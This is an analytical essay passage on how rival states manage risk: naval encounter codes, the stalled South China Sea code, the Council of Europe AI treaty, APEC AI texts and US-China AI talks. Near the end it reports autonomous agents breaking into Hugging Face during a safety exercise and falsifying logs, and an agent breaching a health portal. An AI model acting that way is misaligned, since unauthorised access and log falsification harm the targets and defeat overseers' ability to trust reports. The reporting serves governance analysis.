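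The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) objected that the memorandum did not deal with the two countries' basic differences and so would not prevent some future incidents. The most important difference is over surveillance. The United States holds that its aircraft and ships may gather intelligence anywhere outside territorial limits, and China objects when they do so near its coast. Neither has changed its position. Officers from both sides met in Hawaii in May 2026 to evaluate how they were following the rules. The Chinese navy's statement called the exchange constructive but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

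Even so, the officers meet regularly. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they reviewed the year's implementation from 18 to 20 November, the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

In September 2016, ASEAN and China also issued a joint statement on applying CUES in the South China Sea, two months after an international tribunal ruled that China's broad claims there had no legal basis. Their navies practised the procedures together in 2018.

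### How well the navies have kept to it

Most of the evidence on compliance with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) comes from the US Navy. Koh quotes an American officer who noticed a new "professionalism" in Chinese crews soon after the code was adopted. In October 2019 the commander of the Pacific Fleet said that 99 percent of the fleet's interactions with the Chinese had been safe. Koh concludes that CUES was generally working between navies.

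The remaining one percent included some alarming encounters. In September 2018 the Chinese destroyer Lanzhou passed within about 41 metres of the USS Decatur near a reef in the Spratly Islands. In early 2020 another Chinese warship pointed a laser at an American patrol aircraft west of Guam. The US Navy called this a violation of CUES, but China disputed the American account.

Encounters in the air have gone worse, although the memorandum covers them too. Chinese fighters came within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance aircraft in May 2016 and within about six metres of another in December 2022. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts in the two years to October 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after the American and Chinese presidents met that November, which suggests that pilots' behaviour depended at least partly on political instructions.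 The ASEAN defence ministers have had their own air guidelines since 2018, but the outside powers in the ADMM-Plus have endorsed them only "in principle".

It is therefore hard to tell how much CUES itself has achieved. Nobody has published comparable figures from before 2014, and the US Navy decides what counts as safe. The Chinese navy's good record may also partly reflect which ships CUES covers, if China does its more aggressive work with the coast guard and militia. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard cutter collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. Even though a destroyer was involved, the encounter fell outside the code because the Philippine vessel was not a naval ship.

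### A declaration in place of a code

ASEAN and China exchanged drafts of a code of conduct in March 2000, after China had built structures on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. They could not agree on a code and settled for a political declaration in November 2002. The parties promised to resolve their disputes peacefully, exercise self-restraint and leave uninhabited reefs uninhabited. ASEAN had wanted a ban on new construction at places the claimants already held, but the declaration does not include one. China later built large artificial islands on reefs it had occupied before 2002.

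ASEAN's members pressed harder for a code after China took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012. According to Koh, China became enthusiastic only after the 2016 tribunal ruling, when a code promised to repair its reputation and support its view that outsiders should stay out of the dispute. In June 2018 the parties combined their proposals in a single draft. Koh's comparison of who proposed what shows how far apart they were:

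| Subject | China | ASEAN members |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with outside states | Only after notice, and if no party concerned objects | Vietnam: 60 days' notice. Indonesia: voluntary notice |
| Area covered | No clause | Vietnam: all disputed features and overlapping claims |
| Air defence zones | No clause | Vietnam: a ban |
| Monitoring | Reports by senior officials | Several agree. Vietnam: a commission of foreign ministers |

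China's clause on exercises would restrict the United States most, although the United States has no part in the talks. The Philippines, a US treaty ally, trains with the United States every year. Under the clause, if China objected to an exercise in the South China Sea, the Philippines would have to cancel it or break the code. China also wanted to exclude companies from outside the region from joint work on the marine economy, including oil and gas. Malaysia, whose national oil company works with Western firms, proposed that the parties stay free to cooperate with foreign countries and private companies "of their choosing".

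The draft is regional in form, but these clauses, like the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, would affect the balance between the great powers. In 1999, a Philippine official took the opposite approach and suggested inviting Japan, South Korea and the United States to accept the code too. China opposes including them.

### Eighty percent of the paragraphs

Diplomats told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that the first two readings of the draft covered only the least controversial parts (*Is Beijing warming to South China Sea code of conduct?*). That year the parties began a third reading and set 2026 as the target. *Trung Quốc và ASEAN đạt tiến triển trong đàm phán* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026) reports that they met at least monthly under the Philippine chairmanship and held ten or more major rounds in 2026.

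The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced on 14 November that negotiators had provisionally agreed on 77 percent of the code's paragraphs, and the next day she raised the figure to about 80 percent. The Straits Times' *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) reports that they had settled one of four major issues, the code's relationship to the 2002 declaration. The other three were still open: the code's legal force, the area it covers, and the meaning of some sensitive terms.

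The percentage overstates the progress of the talks, because it counts a paragraph on search and rescue the same as one on legal force. Koh found a similar imbalance in 2018, when every party had ideas for practical cooperation but few wanted to restrict anyone's navy. The negotiators have not published the text, so it is unclear whether it still includes China's clause on exercises.

The dispute over which areas the code should cover is largely about the Paracel Islands, which China holds and Vietnam claims. Vietnam wants the code to cover them, while China says there is nothing to discuss because they are Chinese. Some ASEAN members regard the islands as a matter for China and Vietnam alone. Interaksyon's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026) quotes Koh as saying that such divisions within ASEAN had slowed the talks, and that concluding them would take "major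 concessions".

Southeast Asian states are usually said to want a binding code and China to oppose one, but in ABP Live's *South China Sea* (2026), the German political scientist Andreas Ufen says that some ASEAN governments also have reservations, since they would have to ratify a treaty at home. China, he says, sees little reason to restrict itself while it is getting its way. The parties also disagree about what counts as an incident. If the term covers only military force, the new code, like CUES, would not cover the use of water cannon at Scarborough Shoal.

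Lazaro thought another five or six months would be enough. ASEAN's secretary-general expects the talks to finish in 2027 under Singapore's chairmanship, according to CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude*. Earlier forecasts were just as confident. In 2019, for example, China's foreign minister said the code could be ready within three years.

### Why one text got through

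Captains on both sides want to avoid a collision, and CUES lets them do so without deciding who owns the water. It also leaves a navy free to sail with whichever allies it likes. The drafters of the political code will soon have to address who owns the water, because they have to say where the code applies.

The navies succeeded largely because they attempted less. CUES mostly consists of things competent captains would do anyway. But bad relations alone do not explain why the political code is late, since ASEAN and China agreed to apply CUES in 2016, when their relations over the sea were about as bad as they have ever been. China was also among the parties that proposed including CUES procedures in the 2018 draft.

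Naval officers still needed political permission. China blocked CUES in 2012 and accepted it in 2014, probably more because Beijing's view of the risks had changed than because the drafting had improved. The symposium helped by having a text ready when that view changed, much as the Stockholm negotiators did in 1986.

For AI, this favours procedures over limits. Engineers from rival countries could plausibly write common rules for reporting a dangerous failure, and their governments could then adopt the rules bilaterally. A cap on training runs would be more like the political code for the South China Sea, because it would affect national strength and the rights of outside companies.

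### A rule for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The symposium could extend CUES to vehicles steered by software. The 2014 text already counts drones as naval aircraft. It does not mention uncrewed ships, though a navy-owned one would seem to fit its definition of a support vessel. In December 2016, the United States and China disputed the status of an American underwater glider that a Chinese navy crew had taken from the sea off the Philippines. The United States said it was a naval vessel with sovereign immunity, while China said its sailors had removed an unidentified object that might endanger shipping. China returned the glider five days later.

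A new annex might contain four rules:

- An uncrewed vehicle broadcasts its nationality and the fact that nobody is aboard.
- A human officer answers radio calls to an uncrewed ship within two minutes.
- The vehicle keeps at least half a nautical mile from crewed ships unless both sides agree otherwise.
- If it loses contact with its operators, it sends a standard warning and follows a published routine, such as slowing down and holding its course.

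Suppose an American uncrewed ship and a Chinese frigate are five nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 20 knots each. They close at 40 knots and would meet in seven and a half minutes. If the officer takes the full two minutes to answer, the gap shrinks by 1.3 miles and five and a half minutes remain to agree on who turns. Two aircraft approaching each other at 150 knots each would cover the same five miles in one minute. A radio rule is nearly useless for them, so the annex would have to specify which way each one turns automatically.

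The frigate's crew could check much of this themselves. Their radar measures the distance, their receivers pick up the broadcast, and they can time the reply. They could also detect a fire-control radar pointed at them. Both navies could bring their recordings to the yearly review, and neither would need inspectors or a secretariat.

The crew of a frigate that met a ship run by software could not tell who or what was making the ship's decisions. The officer on the radio might be watching fifty ships and controlling none of them, and the voice might not belong to a person, since software can now hold such a conversation. If the ship swerved towards the frigate, its owners could blame a fault, as they could if a drone strayed across a border. The crew also could not tell what would make the software fire a weapon.

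A long record of good behaviour would help less than it does with human crews. If 300 independent encounters pass without a breach, a standard statistical rule puts the true breach rate below about one percent, with 95 percent confidence. That estimate holds only until the next software update, which the other navy would not see. The encounters would also have been mostly in peacetime, while the other navy worries more about a crisis.

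The annex could solve part of this problem by holding the owner responsible for every breach, whatever the cause. CUES already states that it does not excuse a commander's negligence. An uncrewed ship has no commander aboard, so each navy would have to name a responsible officer ashore. A navy would then gain less by blaming its software, although the other side would still not know whether a second ship was about to do the same. The two governments could explain breaches to each other through their new AI incident channel, but neither could verify the other's explanation.

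Drafters could build on existing work. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) includes a code of conduct and a policy on detecting and avoiding other vessels. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been preparing a code for autonomous merchant ships, and IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) shows that its members were still proposing changes in April. The symposium accepts suggestions for CUES from any competent source, and the United States and China could attach the resulting rules to their memorandum, as they did with the air annex.

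An annex that navies wrote for themselves would still not cover the coast guards or the militia. Both can afford uncrewed boats, and a small, unmarked one could belong to almost anyone.

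## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and governments outside Europe can join. Unlike ASEAN's texts on AI and the navies' rules for encounters at sea, it will be legally binding once enough governments ratify it.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member countries, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. China is not a member and took no part in negotiating the AI treaty. Russia joined in 1996 but left in March 2022, as the other members were expelling it for invading Ukraine. The committee that drafted the treaty held its first full meeting the following month.

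### Who wanted what

The organisation's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, opened the talks to the EU and to states that shared the Council's "values and aims". According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-members took part: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries. They were observers, and only the 46 members could vote. Even so, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews, finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The United States had influence without a vote because the other governments wanted it to sign.

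The longest dispute was over private companies. American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. American industry groups also lobbied against binding duties for companies. SIIA, a software trade association, and two other groups warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken against surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body.

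The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. The talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan had threatened not to sign. Two months later the negotiators settled on a text that lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. The EU could accept this because its own AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. Germany, France and several other EU members also preferred a looser treaty with many parties to a strict one with few.

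According to Hoxtell, American officials argued that the treaty should cover national security uses of AI, so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on them. EU members, which had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, refused, and the United States gave way. The Biden administration also saw the treaty as a possible tool in its rivalry with China. The negotiators were mostly like-minded governments agreeing on rules for governments like themselves, which is easier than agreeing on limits with an opponent.

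### Duties and exemptions

If a welfare office uses an AI system to reject someone's claim, Article 14 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires the government to make sure the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Article 15 requires governments to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. Other articles cover equality (10), privacy (11) and the reliability of AI systems (12).

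Article 16 comes closest to a rule on AI safety. Governments must adopt or maintain measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Governments must also consider whether to ban particular uses. The explanatory report suggests that testing could include access for independent auditors. But the treaty doesn't list dangerous capabilities or specify which test results would make a model too risky to release, so two governments could apply very different standards and both comply.

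Article 3 sets out which activities the treaty covers:

| Activity | Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by public bodies and companies acting for them | 1(a) | The treaty applies |
| AI use by other companies | 1(b) | Governments must address the risks but can choose how |
| Protection of national security | 2 | Governments need not apply the treaty, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic processes |
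| Research and development before a system is available for use | 3 | Outside the treaty, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | 4 | Outside the treaty |

A government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the duties, and the EU said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The explanatory report says such measures can be voluntary, so a government could meet its obligation by encouraging companies to follow a code of conduct. Article 34 forbids reservations except one for federal states, but governments have less need for reservations when the treaty already gives them this much choice.

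The research exemption matters most for a commitment on compute. A company training a model has not yet made it available for use, so the training would normally fall outside the treaty, however many chips it takes. The explanatory report adds that once a company releases a model, the model's design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the treaty does not define "made available for use".

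The defence exemption uses wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The drafters therefore had little freedom to include military AI, even if their governments had wanted to.

### Reports without inspectors

A government that joins must report within two years, and periodically after that, on how it is applying the treaty to public bodies and companies. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat. The conference, supported by Council of Europe staff, can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. The treaty leaves detailed checking to each country, which must have its own independent oversight body.

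Article 25 requires parties to exchange useful information about AI, including about risks that emerge in research. This exchange could become a channel for warnings about dangerous models. However, the duty applies only "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline for warnings and does not list the incidents that would require one.

Suppose a company in one of these countries secretly starts the 29,000-chip training run from the earlier example. Its government could send the conference a complete and truthful report on its AI laws without mentioning the run, or even knowing about it. The conference has no register of chips to compare with the report and no right to enter the data centre. The run would not be a breach anyway, because the treaty sets no limit on compute. Checking a safety commitment would be just as difficult, because the conference has no right to test a model or see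 a developer's results.

The promise that security agencies will respect international law is also hard to check. Article 24 requires reports only on the activities in the first two rows of the table, so a government does not have to tell the conference how its intelligence services use AI.

The Council of Europe runs inspections in another field. Under a 1987 convention, its anti-torture committee can visit any place of detention in a participating country, often without warning the site, and interview detainees in private. Russia admitted the committee to detention sites in Chechnya, although it blocked the publication of most of its reports. This is a rare example of a great power letting a regional organisation's inspectors into sensitive buildings. It is an imperfect model for AI, because prisoners can describe what has happened to them and a prison contains no militarily useful technology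 that an inspector might steal. Still, the AI treaty's follow-up is weak because its negotiators chose to make it so, not because the organisation is generally incapable of more.

Some parties may check companies much more closely under their own laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models they offer in the EU that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can demand documents and test the models itself. The AI treaty does not require the Commission to share the results with other parties, so they would learn that the EU has a system of checks but not necessarily what the checks found.

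The AI treaty will be the reverse of the Stockholm Document, with legal force but no inspections.

### One ratification by October 2026

By late October 2026, two years after it opened for signature, the treaty had 21 signatories and one party. The signatories were the EU, Britain, Ukraine, 13 other European countries, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay (Dutch government treaty database, status list for *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU signed for its 27 members. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe (2026)).

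The EU is the only party to the convention. It ratified on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026), after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. The treaty then takes effect three to four months later. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force in April 2027.

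The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, so it would not be bound even if the treaty were in force. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and with it much of the policy behind the American negotiating position. A year later it announced that the United States would leave the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Trump's opposition to "globalist" AI regulation also makes ratification unlikely. Complying might require little change, since guidance from April 2025 still requires federal agencies to test and assess high-impact AI systems, and the treaty would let the United States rely on voluntary measures for companies. The United States was still listed as a signatory in October, but its signature reflects the Biden administration's policy more than Trump's.

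### A standard for others to join

Supporters see a regional treaty as a practical way to start a wider one, because a smaller group can agree on a text that others join later. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* quotes Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, on the need for a legal standard with support "in different continents". The EU had its own reason to welcome the treaty. After the first signatures, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that Europe's AI Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

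The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, shows that a regional organisation can write rules that spread well beyond its region. It now has more than 75 parties, including the United States and Japan, and many other countries have used it as a model for their own laws. The AI convention may also spread well beyond Europe if enough governments ratify it.

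But Russia and China never joined the cybercrime convention, even as its membership grew over twenty-four years, and Russia was a Council of Europe member for most of that time. Russia objected, among other things, to a rule that lets investigators in one country obtain some data stored in another without asking its government. Russia and China supported a separate UN treaty, which they both signed in Hanoi in October 2025. They may have objected to the forum as much as to the rule, but a right to inspect foreign data centres would raise a stronger version of the same sovereignty complaint.

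Rights groups have criticised the AI treaty mainly for its exemptions. A joint letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* called on negotiators to cover companies and public bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also regretted the unequal treatment of companies (CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*). SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the text "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about enforcement. SecurityWeek adds that a government can describe almost anything as national security when international tensions are high.

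These critics are mostly worried about surveillance and discrimination, but the same exemptions also exclude the subjects that matter most between the United States and China, which compete over weapons, intelligence and the training of more capable models. Article 3 excludes weapons, so a government could comply fully while building AI for its armed forces as fast as it could. The article also makes coverage of intelligence optional and largely excludes model training.

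Supporters can fairly reply that the treaty is about human rights and that nobody negotiated it as arms control. The concessions also helped secure the American signature, but the United States has not yet ratified the treaty and China has not joined. If anything, the security exemption removed an obstacle to Chinese membership that American officials had wanted to keep.

The treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could later negotiate a protocol on reporting large civilian training runs. They would still have to decide whether to let China join. Under Article 31, a state that took no part in the original negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party. If the United States ratified, it could keep China out, and Ukraine could do the same to Russia.

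## APEC and the talks between the United States and China

The United States helped found APEC in 1989, China joined in 1991, and Russia joined in 1998. By contrast, China would need every party's consent to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. APEC is an economic forum and has never negotiated arms control, but its leaders meet every year, which gives the American and Chinese presidents a regular occasion to talk. In 2025, APEC's leaders adopted a document on AI that both governments accepted.

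### Economies rather than states

APEC calls its 21 members "economies" rather than countries, which lets Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside China. Taiwan uses the name Chinese Taipei and sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting instead of its president. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, has no seat in the ASEAN forums. Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, which has data centres in Johor, are also APEC members. India, the European Union and the Gulf states are not, so a company avoiding an APEC rule would have many other places to operate.

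APEC members work by consensus, and their promises are voluntary and non-binding (City News Service, *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI*, 2026). Many staff at the Singapore secretariat are officials on loan from member governments. The staff organise meetings and manage projects but have no inspection powers.

APEC's commitments are voluntary, but they can be precise. At their 2012 summit in Vladivostok, APEC's leaders agreed to cut tariffs on 54 environmental goods to 5 percent or less by the end of 2015. The United States, China and Russia all accepted the limit and the deadline. Most members complied, some of them late. Because governments publish their tariffs, exporters could check compliance without inspectors. Commitments about AI training runs would be harder to check this way because most of the evidence is private.

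### The Gyeongju initiative

South Korea hosted the 2025 summit in Gyeongju and made AI one of its priorities. The leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 alongside their declaration. South Korea's presidential office called the initiative the first global agreement on AI cooperation that both the United States and China had joined, according to The Korea Herald's *Gyeongju Declaration casts APEC's new creed around AI, culture industry* (2025). That claim is hard to defend, because both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

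The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Gyeongju text as published by APEC. The leaders set out three objectives: economic growth, wider participation in AI, and investment in infrastructure. They most often use the verb "encourage", as when they encourage "voluntary economy-level AI readiness and impact reviews". They also promote the "voluntary exchange" of policies, while acknowledging that members have different approaches. They set no limit on training models, and they do not ask anyone to test a model before release or to notify neighbouring economies of an accident.

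Where the initiative does deal with compute, the leaders want more of it. They list data centres, power sources and grids among the things that need "significant investment". South Korea also offered to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information sharing, and will fund and run it itself.

The emphasis on growth probably explains why the United States agreed. In February 2025 the Trump administration had refused to sign a statement on AI that China signed at a summit in Paris. The leaders at Gyeongju also dropped APEC's usual support for multilateral trade rules. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that analysts saw Washington's influence in the omission, although Trump had flown home before the summit began. The administration will evidently join a multilateral text on AI if the text promotes the industry and includes no call for restraint.

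Two APEC working groups, on the digital economy and on telecommunications, are to review progress at a joint meeting each year, with a final review in 2030. Members will share information about their activities, but the initiative sets no targets for them to meet. The reviews could still be useful, because a government could include the number of advanced chips on its territory in its voluntary readiness review, and others could compare the figure with sales records and satellite images. If the United States and China both did this, APEC would have something like the OSCE's yearly exchange of data on armies, without the inspections. APEC would need no new mandate for this, but neither government has shown any interest in publishing such figures.

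### The Shenzhen Outlook

China, APEC's host in 2026, tried to add more about safety to the group's texts. At an AI forum in July, members agreed to "encourage member economies to consider policies that address risks", according to APEC. This wording does at least mention risks, but a government could comply by considering a policy and then rejecting it.

On 16 November, senior officials discussed a Chinese proposal for a statement on AI, the digital economy and human well-being. The proposal called for action on the risks of developing AI unsafely, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News. The next day, the officials' Chinese chair, Chen Xu, announced that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports. Business leaders meeting in the same city wanted an AI management system based on responsibility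 and security, according to Sputnik's *APEC CEO Summit Calls for Renewed Commitment to Free Trade Environment* (2026).

The presidents and prime ministers agreed to less in their joint text of 19 November, the 23-point Shenzhen Outlook. On regulating AI, they only praise APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", including the Gyeongju initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), which quotes the phrase in Spanish. In another passage, quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, they encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes".

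Those dangers come from criminals, and published accounts of the Outlook do not mention the danger in China's proposal, that developers might build the technology unsafely. The Chinese proposal probably became the separate statement the leaders adopted on using emerging technologies to promote jobs and prosperity. As with the East Asia Summit's statement on online fraud, members found it easier to agree on restraining third parties than on restraining themselves.

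Part of the difficulty was what to call the technology. Taiwan's delegation said that late disputes over the Outlook concerned names and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). It added that this was not simply a dispute between the United States and China, and that APEC members may haggle until the last moment in any year. The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" seems to avoid choosing between the terms. A Russian version of the same sentence, quoted by Vesti, refers to "artificial intelligence and other new technologies". Governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology would struggle to define a threshold for dangerous AI. A limit expressed in chips or FLOP would partly avoid the problem, because applying it would not require them to decide whether the chips were running AI or SI.

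China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the Shenzhen Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026). The Standard also reports that the summit prioritised AI governance. On the published evidence, the leaders gave the subject some attention but made no commitment that another government could verify.

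### What the presidents agreed nearby

American and Chinese presidents have gone further in their own meetings around APEC. On 15 November 2023, during the week of the San Francisco summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in nearby Woodside and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to 世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The two sides did not meet again under that arrangement.

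Biden and Xi met again on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government's account included the same point. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command software, so neither can verify the commitment in practice. But each has its own strong reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war, and a government gives up little by publicly promising what it already intends to do.

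After the 2026 summit, Bessent announced an understanding on keeping humans involved in major military operations. It covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but is less firm, because both governments put the Lima commitment in writing.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant guardrails that each country chooses for itself. The second reading fits better with his vow, made on the same visit, to oppose "globalist" regulation. Without a definition of "guardrails", an American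 company could not tell whether the agreement required anything of it.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for a meeting without APEC's other 18 members. The three issued a declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' account also mentions UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but no provision on AI. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

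China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to a cap on compute. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Beijing argues that it should not join reduction talks while the gap is so large. It could make the same argument against a deal that froze each country's computing power at its current level, because the United States is ahead. An equal cap on the size of training runs would meet that objection better because it would bind the leader first, though the American government would presumably like it less for the same reason.

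The Straits Times reports that smaller countries left out of the three-way format fear the three leaders want to divide the world into spheres of influence. A great-power agreement described as regional could cause similar suspicion, particularly if the smaller members first learned of it from a press conference.

### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They returned to them in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments have described the talks differently.

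| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May | Talks on best practices and on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its first talks in November, and an incident channel | Willing to keep talking to the United States, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI |
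| November | Exchange of methods for testing models before release, and a direct channel for serious incidents | AI should remain under human control |

China's foreign ministry said in May that the two countries, as "major AI powers", should work together to develop and govern the technology (Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). The American side has been more specific about dangers. Bessent said after the September summit that future discussions could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Keeping such capabilities from terrorists is a sensible place to start because it would make both governments safer without affecting the competition between them.

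Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". American and Chinese engineers might learn how their counterparts test a model for dangerous abilities, but not necessarily whether a particular company had run the tests or what it had found.

Sources count the meetings differently. The American government described the November talks as the first. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 counts a September session in the United States, chaired by Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, as the first round, and reports that both sides had confirmed the next for 27 November. If the 2024 Geneva meeting also counts, the November round would be the third. VOA had expected that round during or around the APEC summit, but it was still eight days away when Trump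 left Shenzhen on 19 November, so the summit ended without any published result from the dialogue on testing or incidents.

Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 AI talks between the United States and China. In 2026 the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy took over, and their teams have prepared the next round within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives AI the attention of officials who meet often and have their presidents' confidence, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over soybeans and rare earths. The trade truce of 2025 is due to expire by 10 January 2027, and either government could suspend the AI dialogue to put pressure on the other.

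### When would either side call?

The incident channel would have to handle events like the July attack on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

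OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese platform, the American government could not have sent China an accurate warning before then. Chinese engineers would have seen the intrusion first, and Beijing might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. The channel would have been most useful for letting China ask what was happening, so that the United States could ask its AI companies to check.

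For this to work, both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA. Both have parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. China requires cybersecurity incidents to be reported within a few hours. Its rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a network, but perhaps not one that deceived its developers during a test.

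The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for calls. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials might exchange notices every week under Triolo's trigger and come to treat them as routine, whereas under Chan's they would call rarely, and probably after the damage had occurred.

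It is also unclear whether the channel covers deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it, and could use the channel to call it an accident. The other government would have no right to see the model or its logs. An honest government could also pass on a false account if the logs had been falsified, as happened at Hugging Face.

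The published accounts of the channel do not specify which office will answer, how quickly it must reply, or who may see what it learns. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, and that its survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A company may hesitate to describe a failure if the description could help a Chinese competitor or hacker.

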